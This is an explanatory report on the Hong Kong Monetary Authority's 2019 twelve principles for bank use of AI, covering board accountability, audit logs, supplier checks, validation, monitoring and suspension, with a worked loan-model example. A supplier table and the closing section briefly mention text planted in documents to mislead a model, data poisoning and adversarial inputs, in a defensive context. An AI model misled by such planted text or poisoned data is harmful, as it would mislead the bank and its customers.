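# The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2019 principles on artificial intelligence for banks

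## What the 2019 circular is and why it was issued

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) manages Hong Kong's currency and supervises its banks. On 1 November 2019 it sent all the banks a four-page letter setting out twelve principles for using artificial intelligence (AI). The letter, *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), covers the whole life of an AI system in a bank, from the board's responsibility for it to the procedure for switching it off. It contains no definition of AI, no numerical thresholds and no penalties. The HKMA's later guidance on AI, up to its autumn 2026 papers on AI agents, builds on this letter.

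### The supervisor and the force of its letters

The HKMA was established on 1 April 1993. The Banking Ordinance gives powers over banks to one person, the Monetary Authority, whom the Financial Secretary appoints and who runs the HKMA as its chief executive. The HKMA sets this out in the *Introduction* (2026) to its Guide to Authorization, a handbook for institutions that hold or want a licence.

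Those institutions fall into three tiers, as the HKMA explains in *The Three-tier Banking System*. Licensed banks may run current and savings accounts and take deposits of any size. The other two tiers, restricted licence banks and deposit-taking companies, differ in the amount and term of the deposits they accept. Together, the three tiers are called "authorized institutions". The HKMA sent the 2019 circular to the chief executives of all authorized institutions, which it calls "banks" in the text.

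A circular is a letter in which a supervisor tells the institutions it oversees what it expects of them. It is not a statute. Under the Banking Ordinance, the HKMA can make rules on a short list of subjects (public disclosure, exposure limits, capital, liquidity) after consulting the Financial Secretary and the industry's associations. AI is not on that list, and the 2019 circular cites no section of the Banking Ordinance. Disregarding one of the twelve principles therefore does not in itself break the law. The exception is data protection, where the HKMA mostly restated duties that banks already had under the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance.

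The letter has force because the HKMA can act on its opinion of a bank. In *The Legal and Supervisory Framework* (2026), another chapter of the guide, the HKMA says its guidelines and circulars set out "expectations and requirements" in the areas on which it rates banks. The rating system is called CAMEL, for capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. HKMA examiners normally inspect the major local banks at least once a year and overseas banks every four to five years. They report weaknesses and recommend remedies, and the HKMA then checks whether the bank carries them out. Its view of the bank's risk management goes into the CAMEL rating. For banks incorporated in Hong Kong, the same process helps the HKMA set the minimum capital they must hold, so a bank with careless AI controls could have to hold more capital without a court case.

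When the HKMA wants more assurance, section 59(2) of the Ordinance lets it require a report from the bank's auditors on whether the bank's control systems are adequate. It reserves this for cases such as significant weaknesses in internal controls. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, the HKMA confirmed plans in February 2026 for a further power to appoint "skilled persons", and included the plan in proposed legislation in May. These outside specialists could report on deficiencies in a bank's systems, possibly at the bank's expense. The power could be important for AI because an auditor trained on accounts may be poorly placed to judge a model.

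To keep its licence, a bank must go on meeting the criteria for authorization. The HKMA warns in the introduction to its *Supervisory Policy Manual* (2024), the collection of its standing guidelines, that failure to follow any of them, statutory or not, may call into question whether a bank still meets those criteria. The warning concerns the manual's own modules and does not mention separate circulars such as the one from 2019. But the HKMA also uses the policy framework in its guidance to interpret the criteria, so a circular is still relevant to them.

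The HKMA has discretion over whether to revoke a bank's authorization, and the process is slow. According to its *Revocation and Suspension of Authorization* (2022), the HKMA must consult the Financial Secretary, tell the bank its grounds and ordinarily hear the bank's side. It can also appoint a manager to take control of a problem bank. It is unlikely to take either step over a missing audit log. A bank that ignores the circular should instead expect a critical examination report, followed by supervisors returning to check what has changed.

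The HKMA explains in the manual's introduction that "should", "are expected to" and "must" mark minimum standards, while "should preferably" and "may" mark recommendations. This convention formally belongs to the manual, but it also fits the circular well. For example, banks "should" test their models rigorously before use, but an independent tester is only "preferable".

### Hong Kong's banks in 2019

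The HKMA said that a survey had prompted the circular. In August and September 2019, it had asked 168 institutions about their use of AI, using a questionnaire that the Chinese University of Hong Kong helped to write. The results came out on 23 December, after the circular (HKMA, *Report on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Application in Banking*, 2019). The full study, *Reshaping Banking with Artificial Intelligence*, which the HKMA commissioned from the consulting firm PwC, contains the often-quoted figure that 89% of retail banks had adopted AI or planned to.

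The 89% figure lumps plans together with working systems and leaves out the non-retail banks in the sample. The study's definition of AI is also broad. It includes "expert systems", programs that follow fixed if-then rules, which almost all financial institutions already used, according to the study. If banks answered by that definition, the figure is weak evidence of how many had systems that learn from data, the kind that mainly worried the HKMA.

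In the circular, the HKMA described AI as spreading from customer-facing services, such as chatbots and personalised marketing, to internal automation and the management of fraud and cyber risk. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Retail Banking*, the HKMA's one-page summary of the survey, describes the same trend. The appendix to the full study gives a different order. It lists anti-money-laundering checks, cybersecurity and fraud detection among retail banks' current uses of AI, and chatbots among near-future uses.

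Risk work already made up the largest share of banks' AI uses. *Artificial Intelligence in Banking* (2020), a report by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, reanalysed the survey and found that 57% of the uses banks had adopted or planned were in the "middle office", which handles risk control and compliance. Customer services made up 17%, back-office work 14%, and front-line business such as lending and trading 12%. These are shares of the number of uses, so a small tool counts as much as a system that screens every payment.

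Banks' controls had not quite kept up with their use of AI. Among banks using AI, only 68% regularly reviewed it to identify risks, and only 70% had clear procedures for dealing with defects in a model. Some 54% of respondents found AI specialists hard to hire, and about a third named explaining a model's results as a challenge. Even so, 87% of retail banks and 75% of other banks expected to invest more in AI over the next five years.

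### Earlier guidance, in Hong Kong and abroad

The HKMA had already touched on the subject in a circular of 3 May 2019. It urged banks to adopt the Ethical Accountability Framework of Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data, as Insurance Business reported in *Hong Kong stresses need for data ethics for fintech firms*. The framework came out of an inquiry into the ethics of data processing that the Commissioner had presented in October 2018. The Information Accountability Foundation helped with that inquiry, as Donovan (2019) notes in *Navigating Data Processing Ethics for Fintech in Hong Kong*.

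Under the framework, organisations should handle data in ways that are respectful, beneficial and fair to everyone with an interest in the data, assess how advanced data processing affects those people, and regularly check their algorithms for bias. The framework is expressly non-binding. Cassidy, Birch and colleagues, commercial lawyers writing about the May circular, argued that the HKMA had nonetheless raised the framework's status for banks, because supervisors would probably consider it in their inspections. The same reasoning applies more strongly to the November circular, which set out the HKMA's own expectations rather than recommending another authority's.

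The May circular dealt with personal data. The November principles also cover systems that may use no personal data, such as models that detect intrusions into a bank's network or forecast market prices. In the circular setting out those principles, the HKMA promised separate guidance on consumer protection, which it issued four days later, on 5 November.

Two financial supervisors abroad published AI principles before the HKMA did. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) in November 2018. The Dutch central bank issued SAFEST in July 2019, which adds soundness and skills to Singapore's four and includes seventeen notes on applying the principles. The HKMA wrote that it had regard to sound industry practice and to similar principles from "leading overseas authorities", but it named none. HKIMR discusses both texts as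 part of international practice and considers the HKMA in line with it, but does not call either text a model for the circular. The circular overlaps considerably with them, for instance on the board's accountability and the treatment of outside suppliers, but supervisors facing the same technology could well have arrived at that independently.

### The twelve principles

The HKMA grouped its twelve principles under three headings. Seven fall under design and development, so most of the principles concern work done before customers use a system.

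| Heading | Principle, in short |
|---|---|
| Governance | 1. The board and senior management answer for all AI-driven decisions. |
| Application design and development | 2. Developers have the necessary skill, and managers supervise them. |
| | 3. The bank can explain its AI applications to all relevant parties. |
| | 4. Models learn from relevant data of good quality. |
| | 5. The bank tests trained models rigorously before using them. |
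| | 6. Logs and documents allow a later investigation. |
| | 7. The bank vets and regularly reviews outside suppliers. |
| | 8. AI-driven decisions are ethical and fair, and customers know that AI is involved. |
| On-going monitoring and maintenance | 9. The bank keeps checking that applications perform as intended. |
| | 10. The use of personal data complies with privacy law. |
| | 11. Security controls can deal with attacks aimed at AI models. |
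| | 12. The bank limits the risks and can suspend an application promptly. |

### Principles or detailed rules

The HKMA explained in the circular that it kept the principles general because "overly prescriptive or rigid requirements may inhibit the further development" of AI technologies. Banks could apply the principles in proportion to the nature of their AI applications and the risk involved.

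Proportionality means that a bank need not spend much effort on a harmless tool, but cannot justify minimal effort on a dangerous one. HKIMR gives the example of a system that grants loans automatically, which calls for much closer scrutiny than one that computes basic statistics. It suggests that a bank could judge how much scrutiny it needs by considering how far it relies on models for decisions, how much it has automated, and how much harm a defect would cause. One bank might therefore need an independent test team, while another might need only a short review by its existing risk office.

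The institute adds two arguments that are not in the circular. The first is that existing regulation already covers many aspects of AI, so a new rulebook would partly duplicate it. The second is that supervisors do not want to make a bank's managers less responsible for the technical specifications of its models. A manager with a detailed rule can point to it when something goes wrong. The institute is not neutral, as its deputy chairman was a senior executive of the HKMA, but the second argument is still a good one. In hindsight, there is another good argument against detailed rules. Rules written in 2019 would have fitted the chatbots and fraud models of that time, and banks have since moved on to generative AI, which produces text and images, and to agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

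The circular's drawback is that a bank cannot tell from the text what will suffice. For example, a bank must keep the logs of a lending model for "an appropriate period of time" and make the model explainable to a level "appropriate and commensurate with the materiality" of the application. The bank has to guess what these terms require, build the system, and find out at the next examination whether the examiner agrees.

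A study PwC wrote for the HKMA reported that uncertainty over regulation had made banks conservative, because they feared investing heavily in a system and then learning that it did not comply. The survey behind the study predates the circular, so the circular cannot have caused that caution. But the study, which came out seven weeks after the circular and discusses it, still lists topics that would benefit from discussion with the supervisor. These include the use of real customer data in development, the use of cloud platforms, and how far a model may process a case from start to finish without a human decision. The study directs banks with such questions to the HKMA's Fintech Supervisory Chatroom, which dates from 2017 and aims to give feedback within seven working days.

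The HKMA's fullest reply came more than six years later, in a speech titled "From Principles to Practices" by Carmen Chu, its executive director for banking supervision. Chu (2026), in *Keynote Speech at ALB Hong Kong Regulatory and Compliance Summit 2026*, called guiding principles "important starting points rather than the destination" and asked what they mean in practice. She answered that the supervisor and banks work this out together, case by case. Banks try out generative AI in a sandbox, a controlled setting where the HKMA comments on their safeguards. By then the sandbox was supporting over 40 uses, and more than half of the first group's trials had gone into regular operation. She also pointed to training and to Project Noor, an international effort to build a tool for explaining AI models.

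Chu's reply was about principles in general and did not name the 2019 circular, but it applies to the circular too. It is a fair answer for a bank inside the sandbox, which gets comments on its own system before committing to it. A small bank outside has to wait until the HKMA publishes what the others learned. Banks also still reported difficulty with regulation. In a January 2025 survey of banks, 59% of respondents named regulatory frameworks as a challenge in adopting financial technology, and the HKMA's *Fintech Promotion Blueprint* (2026) still lists evolving regulation among the barriers. These findings concern all financial technology, though, and a bank that finds regulation difficult could just as easily be objecting to too many rules as to vague ones.

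### Adoption since 2019

Banks took up AI despite any remaining uncertainty. In October 2025, Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, wrote in its *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"* that 75% of surveyed banks had integrated AI into their operations, up from 59% in 2022. He credited the HKMA's research and training and did not mention the circular.

The 75% comes from the same January 2025 survey, reported in the HKMA's *Fintech Adoption* (2025). The HKMA invited all licensed banks with significant operations in Hong Kong, including every retail bank and the major branches of foreign banks. It received 56 submissions covering 58 institutions, because some banks in the same group answered jointly. It calculated percentages from the submissions, so 75% means 42 of the 56. The survey did not cover restricted licence banks or deposit-taking companies, which also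 received the 2019 circular.

The newer figure is lower than the 89% reported in 2019, but the two are not directly comparable because the earlier one covered only retail banks and included those that only had plans to adopt AI. The HKMA also observed that some of the technology banks had adopted was still at a basic or intermediate level. A bank counts as an adopter whether it has one modest AI tool or uses a model to decide on loans.

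## Who is responsible, what records are kept and how suppliers are checked

Suppose a bank wants to use a model to approve or refuse personal loan applications. Four of the twelve principles cover how the bank organises this work: who is responsible for the model (principle 1), who builds it (principle 2), what records the bank keeps (principle 6) and how it checks outside suppliers (principle 7). A bank would act on them in roughly that order, though one that buys its model has to choose the supplier before it can finish designing the records.

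### The board's responsibility

Under principle 1, a bank's board and senior management "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions", even though some AI applications learn from experience and make decisions on their own. The HKMA expects directors and senior managers to set up governance and risk controls for AI, and to define the role of each of the "three lines of defence" in developing and monitoring it.

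The three lines are a common way of dividing risk work in a bank. The business that takes a risk is the first line, the risk and compliance staff who check that business are the second, and internal audit is the third. The HKMA left it to banks to work out what this means for AI. For the loan model, the division could look like this:

| Line | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| First: the lending department and its developers | States the model's purpose, builds it and proposes the score below which it refuses a loan | Watches refusals, defaults and complaints every day, and corrects faults |
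| Second: risk and compliance | Challenges the data, the design and the cut-off score, and can block the launch | Sets limits on the model's use and orders a review when results drift |
| Third: internal audit | Checks that the approval process works | Traces a sample of refused loans through the records and reports to the board |

The HKMA allows either the second line or the third line, internal audit, to independently validate a model. If internal audit validates the model, it cannot later give an independent opinion on how well the validation was done. A bank with enough staff would do better to leave validation to the second line.

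The circular also leaves open how much the board must decide itself. Given proportionality, the board need not approve a chatbot that gives branch opening hours. It could approve a general policy and the few applications that can do serious harm, and delegate the rest. The HKMA's *Practice Guide on Cloud Adoption* (2026), its handbook for banks that rent computing services over the internet, contains methods that would also work for AI, such as writing the board's responsibility into committee charters, tying it to senior managers' performance objectives, and sending the board regular reports on incidents and risk indicators.

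A bank has not met principle 1 if nobody can name the manager who approved the loan model or the one with authority to stop it. Blaming the software is also a bad sign. Raymond Chan signed the 2019 circular as the HKMA's head of banking supervision. In January 2026, by then its executive director for enforcement and anti-money-laundering, he told the Asian Financial Forum that AI sometimes makes decisions it used only to assist with. He said the HKMA will never accept a bank's excuse that the machine caused problems found in its internal controls, according to the newspaper The Standard (2026).

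Chan was talking about AI agents, but he added no new duty to the one he had signed six years earlier. His warning also concerned internal controls, not every wrong answer. A loan model will refuse some people who would have repaid, just as loan officers do, and the HKMA accepted in the circular that even robust AI "may deliver unintended outcomes". The board has a problem when it cannot show that anyone was monitoring for such outcomes. Chan also told banks that standing still was not an option, so he did not mean to discourage them from using AI.

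### Skilled developers and people to supervise them

Under principle 2, a bank should make sure that its developers have the necessary competence and experience. Senior managers should check that there is an effective way to supervise the developers, and should run programmes to recruit, train and retain skilled staff. The HKMA did not specify qualifications, a team size or a method of supervision. For the loan model, a second developer could review every code change, and a head of modelling could approve it before it reaches customers.

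Supervising developers is probably harder to arrange than making sure they are competent, because a manager who cannot follow a developer's work can check only that the paperwork is complete. The principle also covers only the people who design and build AI, although the three lines of defence depend equally on risk staff and auditors who understand it. The HKMA's cloud guide comes closer to covering them by listing technical expertise within governance and risk functions as good practice.

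Such people were already hard to hire in 2019. Chris Yip, who runs financial crime compliance at BOC Hong Kong, said that AI agents save time and resources but increase the need for people who deeply understand how the models operate, according to The Standard. Lai (2026) reported in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry had welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, but that smaller banks could have difficulty with model governance. A small bank that buys its models needs fewer developers, but it still needs someone who can tell whether the supplier's claims are true.

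The HKMA intends to work with banks on a training and recruitment plan for 2026 to 2030, which includes a review of its competency standards for bank staff. The plan should help over time, but it concerns banking skills in general.

Banks tend to discover a shortfall under principle 2 when something breaks. For example, a bank may find that its loan model is refusing everyone with a certain type of employment contract, but the developer who wrote that part has left and nobody else dares to change it. An examiner could find the problem earlier by asking when a supervisor last sent a developer's work back. If this has never happened, the developers may be unsupervised, though their work may also have been exceptionally good.

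### Records that allow an investigation

Principle 6 is meant to ensure that a bank can track the results of an AI application continuously and gather evidence when there is an incident or an unfavourable outcome. The HKMA expects banks to build audit logs and produce documentation during the design phase, because a bank often cannot recreate them afterwards. For example, a year after a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, the applicant's credit record may have changed, the developers may have retrained the model and the lending department may have moved the cut-off score. Running the loan application through the model again would then not show why the bank refused it.

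The HKMA did not list what a log should contain. To reconstruct one refused loan, an investigator would need at least:

- the application number and the time of the decision;
- the data exactly as the model received them, with the source and date of each item;
- the version of the model and the cut-off score in force that day;
- the applicant's score and the factors that lowered it most;
- any fixed rule that the bank applied as well, such as a limit on debt relative to income;
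- the name of any employee who reviewed the case, what that person saw and whether they changed the result;
- what the bank told the applicant, and when.

A log might show that an applicant scored 580 when the cut-off was 600, but only the design documents can show why the bank chose 600, what tests supported the choice and who approved it.

Banks must also decide how long "an appropriate period of time" is. A complaint may arrive within weeks, but a pattern of unfair refusals may become visible only after thousands of decisions, so a bank that deletes its logs after a few months might never find it. But Hong Kong's privacy law does not let organisations keep personal data longer than they need. One solution is to keep full records for as long as complaints are likely, and after that only records without names. The HKMA has still not specified a period. In its 2026 cloud guide, it again tells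 banks to retain information about discontinued services for "an appropriate period".

The HKMA is more specific about inventories in that guide. It describes good practice as keeping a list of all cloud assets, with the owner and importance of each, and a register of the functions they support, including the data involved, the provider, the processing location and the law governing the contract. The 2019 circular has no equivalent for AI. A bank would still be wise to keep an inventory of its AI systems, because it cannot log the decisions of a system its risk staff don't know about.

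Internal audit can test whether a bank meets principle 6 by picking one loan refusal from a year ago and asking the lending department to reconstruct the decision. If the department can show only that the loan was refused, and not which version of the model was used, the bank's records are inadequate, however much data it has stored.

### Suppliers whose models the bank cannot inspect

When a bank relies on outside vendors to develop AI applications, principle 7 calls for due diligence "having regard to the applicable principles" of the circular, followed by periodic reviews of the service. The other principles therefore also serve as a checklist for suppliers. This works well when a firm builds a loan model to order, because the bank can ask to see the training data, test results and design documents.

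It works less well for a large general-purpose model. Suppose the bank pays for access to a language model that reads applicants' documents and drafts a credit assessment. The supplier discloses neither the training data nor the model's weights, the numbers that training has set and that determine its output. Some of the checklist is still within the bank's reach:

| Principle | What the bank can check | What it must take from the supplier |
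|---|---|---|
| 3. Explainability | Whether staff can trace each statement in a draft to the applicant's documents | How the model arrived at its wording |
| 4. Data quality | The documents that the bank feeds in | What the model learned from |
| 5. Validation | The error rate on the bank's own past cases | The supplier's tests |
| 6. Auditability | The bank's inputs, the drafts and the stated model version | Whether the model has changed under the same name |
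| 11. Cybersecurity | Whether text planted in a document can mislead the model | The security of the supplier's own systems |
| 12. Suspension | Whether staff can do the work without the model | Warning before the supplier withdraws it |

Testing the drafts helps the bank considerably, but it cannot replace knowledge of the training data. A model may do well on a thousand past cases and still fail on a kind of applicant those cases did not include. "Having regard to" a principle is a looser standard than meeting it, so a bank could reasonably accept this gap if a loan officer checks every draft against the documents. The gap would be much harder to defend if the model refused loans by itself. The bank remains accountable under principle 1 in both cases, and if it cannot obtain enough evidence for a use, it should choose a more modest one.

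Principle 7 covers vendors who develop AI "applications", so a bank that builds its own application on a purchased model could argue that the principle does not cover the supplier, which provided only a component. The wording leaves room for this argument, although it would be a poor defence given principle 1.

A bank's due diligence is weak if its file holds the supplier's brochures and security certificates but no test by the bank itself. If the bank learns from its customers that the supplier has updated the model, its periodic review is also weak.

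### What the cloud and third-party guidance adds

Banks usually use a large model that runs on its supplier's servers as a cloud service. According to the HKMA, cloud projects make up about 80% of the technology outsourcing that banks must report, and a third to a half of those projects involve critical systems. The HKMA's 2026 guide is therefore relevant to many purchases of AI, and is much more concrete than principle 7.

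Contracts should at minimum give the bank the audit and access rights it needs, let the HKMA access information in the cloud for its examinations, and include safeguards on subcontractors. Banks should also use their audit rights regularly. Baker McKenzie's *Contract requirements* shows that such terms were already familiar in Hong Kong outsourcing. The guide's advice on suppliers that refuse access is more useful. A bank may then rely on independent assurance reports, provided it recognises their limits. If the reports cover too little, it can commission an audit or share one with other banks. Sharing would suit small banks that cannot afford their own.

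The HKMA also lists good practices that banks may adopt where appropriate. They include access to the supplier's logs until an incident is resolved, notice (for example, 12 months) before a supplier ends a critical service, and tested exit plans that identify substitutes.

These measures mostly protect security and continuity. An audit of a data centre will not show what data a model was trained on, and notice that a service will end does not help when the supplier replaces the model but keeps the service running. A bank would have to negotiate separately for notice of new versions. Lai (2026), in *Contract negotiation tops tech sovereignty for banks in Asia*, reported that banks in the region remained focused on service agreements as regulatory pressure rose. It is unclear whether a small bank could get special terms from a large AI company.

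Attackers can also get into a bank through its suppliers. In 2023, the HKMA examined how banks manage this risk and published the sound practices it found in *Managing cyber risk associated with third-party service providers* (2023). It returned to the subject in June 2026 because new AI models could make attacks faster and more frequent. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) instructs banks to assess their suppliers' defences and to make sure that any supplier they need during recovery has the resources to help.

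Broader guidance is coming. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published twelve principles on suppliers in December 2025. Nine are for banks and three are for supervisors, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The committee's *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025) extend the traditional idea of outsourcing to a wider range of third-party arrangements. Similar guidance would make it hard to argue that the supplier of a component falls outside the rules.

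The HKMA said in its annual report for 2025 that it would develop guidance for applying the Basel principles in Hong Kong. It appears not to have issued any by early December 2026. Its circular of 1 June, *Operational Resilience* (2026), promised further guidance only "as necessary". Singapore's supervisor consulted on its own guidelines in March, according to CMS's *MAS Consultations on Third Party Risk Management & Updated Operational Risk Management Guidelines* (2026). The European Banking Authority issued final guidelines in September, but they concern services other than information technology, as Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) notes. A separate EU law covers technology suppliers.

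### How supervisors check this work

The HKMA carried out 138 on-site examinations in 2025, one of them on model risk management. In 2024 it carried out 119, none of them on model risk. These figures come from the *Banking Stability* chapter of its annual report for 2025.

The single examination of model risk is a poor measure of how closely the HKMA looks at AI. Model risk includes conventional statistical models, so the examination may not have involved AI. Examiners could also have looked at AI under other headings, such as operational and technology risk (28 examinations in 2025) or money laundering (another 28). The count also excludes off-site work. The HKMA carried out nine thematic reviews of model risk in 2025, up from seven, and some of its off-site reviews on money laundering covered AI that monitors suspicious activity. It also commissioned three reports from outside firms under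 section 59(2) of the Banking Ordinance but did not publish their subjects.

The HKMA does not count AI separately, so outsiders cannot tell how many banks had their AI checked, but specialist scrutiny of models looks rare. The HKMA supervised 176 banks at the end of 2025. If the one examination and the nine thematic reviews each covered a single bank, at least 166 banks had neither that year. At most banks, the only specialists likely to look at a model in a given year are those in the second and third lines of defence.

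The HKMA monitors banks' use of AI more closely when it is used against financial crime. Banks with significant operations in Hong Kong have submitted plans to use AI for this purpose. More than 30% of them already used AI tools to monitor transactions, and the HKMA expects that share to pass 80% within two years. In a June circular, the HKMA (2026) told these banks to keep reviewing their plans and to report progress and new uses when asked. It also intends to explore using AI agents in its own reviews and examinations, which could allow its few model specialists to cover more banks.

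## Testing an AI system before use, monitoring it and stopping it

After a bank decides who is responsible for its loan model, it has to build, test and monitor the model. Six more of the twelve principles cover this work: explainability (principle 3), data quality (4), validation (5), monitoring (9), cybersecurity (11) and contingency plans (12). The circular sets no thresholds, so the figures for the loan model below are illustrative, and the bank in the example chose the model's limits itself.

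### Explaining a refused loan

Under principle 3, AI applications should be explainable to all relevant parties. The HKMA accepts "no black-box excuse", so a bank cannot defend a decision by saying that nobody can see inside the model. How much the bank must be able to explain depends on the application's materiality, meaning how much is at stake.

The HKMA expects banks to address explainability during the design phase, when they can still choose a different type of model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), distinguishes interpretability from explainability. People can follow the inner workings of an interpretable model, such as a decision tree made of if-then rules. They cannot follow those of a neural network with thousands of interacting parameters, but they may still be able to explain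 why it produced a particular output.

Suppose the loan model gives an applicant a score of 580, when the cut-off is 600 and the average score is 640. SHAP splits the 60-point shortfall from the average among the applicant's details: existing debts took off 45 points, a short time in the job took off 25, and a good income added 10. LIME changes the details slightly, reruns the model and fits a simpler model to the results, to show which details matter most in cases like this one. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as HK$2,000 less in monthly debt repayments.

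The applicant would probably find the counterfactual most useful. Someone testing the model needs to know how it treats thousands of applicants, which no single explanation can show.

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, an explanation produced by these methods may not reflect what the model did, may change drastically after a small change in the data, and may look plausible even when it is wrong. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, but a bank can at least check whether its explanations are stable. If adding HK$10 to an applicant's income changes the main reason for refusal from debt to time in the job, the bank should not give either reason to the applicant. If a simpler model predicts defaults almost as well, the bank can avoid much of the problem by using it.

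### Checking the training data

Principle 4 requires data of good quality and relevance. The HKMA suggested that banks measure accuracy, completeness, timeliness and consistency, and report problems to whoever is responsible for fixing them. To measure these qualities in the income field of the loan data, a bank could check that each figure matches the applicant's payslip, that none is missing, that each dates from the time of the application, and that the bank has not mixed monthly and annual incomes.

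The bank has 50,000 past loans to learn from, and 1,500 of the records lack an income. Completeness is therefore 97%, below the bank's own standard of 98%, so the developers escalate the problem to the lending department, which has to find at least 500 of the missing incomes.

The developers could instead delete all 1,500 records, which would meet the bank's standard by making the remaining data 100% complete. But if most of the missing incomes belong to self-employed people, this would make the model worse, because it would learn much less about the self-employed. The bank should find out whose incomes are missing before deciding what to do.

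Banks in the HKMA's generative AI sandbox had to make similar choices. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*, published in October 2025, describes the first round of trials, which covered 15 uses at 10 banks. It lists three ways to handle missing data: estimate the value, mark it as "Unknown", or drop a non-essential field that is often empty. Income is essential to a loan model, so only the first two would be suitable here. Preparing the data often took at least as much time and resources as adapting the model.

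One bank built a chatbot to answer questions in English and in traditional and simplified Chinese. Its staff copied the training material from the bank's website by hand to make sure it was accurate and relevant. A small trial model performed unevenly across the languages, so the bank produced both Chinese versions of the material from the English one to balance the training data. It then tested the model on new questions and added material on subjects where the answers were weak. The bank found some of its data problems only by testing a model, which suggests that checking the data once at the start is not enough.

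The HKMA chose the trials from more than 40 proposals, partly for their innovation and technical complexity, so the trials are not typical of banks' work with AI. In its covering letter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), the HKMA encouraged banks to use the report's findings but did not require them to.

### Validation before launch

Under principle 5, testing should confirm that a trained model is accurate and suits its purpose. The HKMA prefers an independent tester, who can come from inside the bank or be an outside consultant.

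Banks in the sandbox typically split their data into three parts, in proportions such as 80-10-10. For the loan model, the developers would train on 40,000 records, use 5,000 to compare versions of the model, and keep 5,000 for a final test. Developers call the second part the "validation set", but they have already used it to choose the model, so the independent tester needs the last 5,000 records for the validation that the HKMA wants.

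The model predicted that 4.0% of those 5,000 borrowers would default, and 4.2% did. That is 210 defaults instead of 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a model that gave every borrower a 4% risk would have done equally well, so the tester also checks whether this model can tell risky borrowers from safe ones. Of the 300 borrowers it rated riskiest, 120 defaulted, whereas a random 300 would have included about 13 defaulters. Its precision (the share of flagged borrowers who defaulted) is 40%, and its recall (the share of all defaulters it flagged) is 57%.

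The model could pass even this test and still be wrong about applicants the bank refused. The records cover only people to whom the bank lent money, so nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

Generated text is harder to score. One bank in the sandbox adapted Qwen3-32B, a language model, to write reports on suspicious transactions. It scored the reports with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure, from 0 to 1, how closely a text matches one written by a person. Both scores stayed below 0.02 when the bank gave the model better instructions and a few examples. After the bank trained the model on 1,000 annotated samples, both were above 0.86, which the HKMA called excellent.

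The jump shows that the model learned to write like the bank's experts. It is weaker evidence that the reports were correct, because a report that names the wrong account can still share nearly all its words with a correct report. The bank would also need to check names, amounts and conclusions against the case files.

Users rated 86% of outputs favourably in the first round of trials, and rated over 70% of the generated credit assessments as valuable references. These ratings help a bank judge whether staff want a tool, but users can also give a high rating to an answer that is well written and wrong. Some banks used a second language model to score answers, which lets them check hundreds with little effort. This model can also make mistakes, so the bank should compare a sample of its scores with those of human experts.

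### Monitoring after launch

Under principle 9, the HKMA expects banks to monitor AI applications continuously, review them periodically and re-validate them where appropriate, because the applications can learn from live data and their behaviour may change after launch. A model that no longer learns also needs monitoring, because the borrowers it assesses can change. If unemployment rises, a model trained on data from years when unemployment was low will predict too few defaults.

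Six months after launch, 6% of the loan model's borrowers have defaulted, compared with a predicted 4% for loans of that age. If the bank has made 3,000 loans, that is 180 defaults instead of 120, a difference far too large to be due to chance. By the time borrowers default, the bank has already lent the money. It could have noticed signs of a problem earlier by tracking missed first payments, the share of applications it approved, and whether new applicants still resembled those in the training data.

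If a model keeps learning, the bank must also decide when it has changed enough to count as a new model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing rules on model changes leave this unclear for AI. A cautious bank could freeze its loan model and treat each retraining as a new version that must pass validation before it replaces the old one. This would delay improvements, but the bank would always know which version it had tested.

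In the sandbox report, the HKMA recommends that banks regularly collect new data from approved sources, clean it the same way as the original data and periodically retrain the model. Some banks also set up continuous re-evaluation. But the first trials ran from early 2025 to October that year, so they cannot show how well such arrangements work over several years.

### Suspending the model

Principle 12 covers what a bank does when an AI model goes wrong. The HKMA named three controls to limit the damage: keeping a human in the loop, setting prudent risk limits and checking samples of the output. Banks should also be able to suspend an application promptly and fall back on human intervention or a conventional process.

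The bank could cap the size of loans that the loan model may approve alone, send applications that score close to 600 to a human underwriter, and check one in fifty of the other decisions. The cap limits how much money the bank can lose before it notices a fault.

A bank in the sandbox used a similar arrangement for customer checks. Its model classified information from a search as concerning the customer, concerning somebody else, or "Not Sure". It was bad at recognising unclear cases because its training data contained too few of them. The bank therefore had compliance experts review cases above a set level of uncertainty, and used their decisions to improve the model. This saves the experts time, but they don't see cases in which the model is confident and wrong, so sample checks are needed to catch those.

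When the default rate on the loan model's approvals reaches the bank's limit of 6%, the head of lending suspends the model. The bank goes back to its old scorecard, a fixed table of points for income, debts and repayment history, and underwriters decide the cases that the scorecard does not settle. If the bank receives 200 applications a day and the scorecard settles 120, it needs five underwriters, each handling 16 cases a day, for the other 80. If the bank moved all its underwriters to other jobs after launching the model, it has no working fallback, even if its contingency plan describes one.

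If a recession caused the rise in defaults, the old scorecard will probably underestimate them too, because it was built before the recession. The bank should therefore lend more cautiously until it knows the cause. Meanwhile, the validation team tests the model on the recent loans. If the team finds, for example, that the model is wrong mainly about people who have just changed jobs, the developers can retrain it and submit it for validation again.

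Suspending a model makes applicants wait longer, and the fallback may lead to worse decisions than the model did. A bank that sets its limit on defaults too low will keep switching off a sound model. But if defaults reach the limit and nobody on duty knows how to stop the model, the bank has failed principle 12.

### Attacks on models and attacks by models

Someone may also have caused the extra defaults on purpose. Principle 11 requires security controls that can deal with data poisoning and adversarial attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In an adversarial attack, the attacker gives an unaltered model an input designed to make it err.

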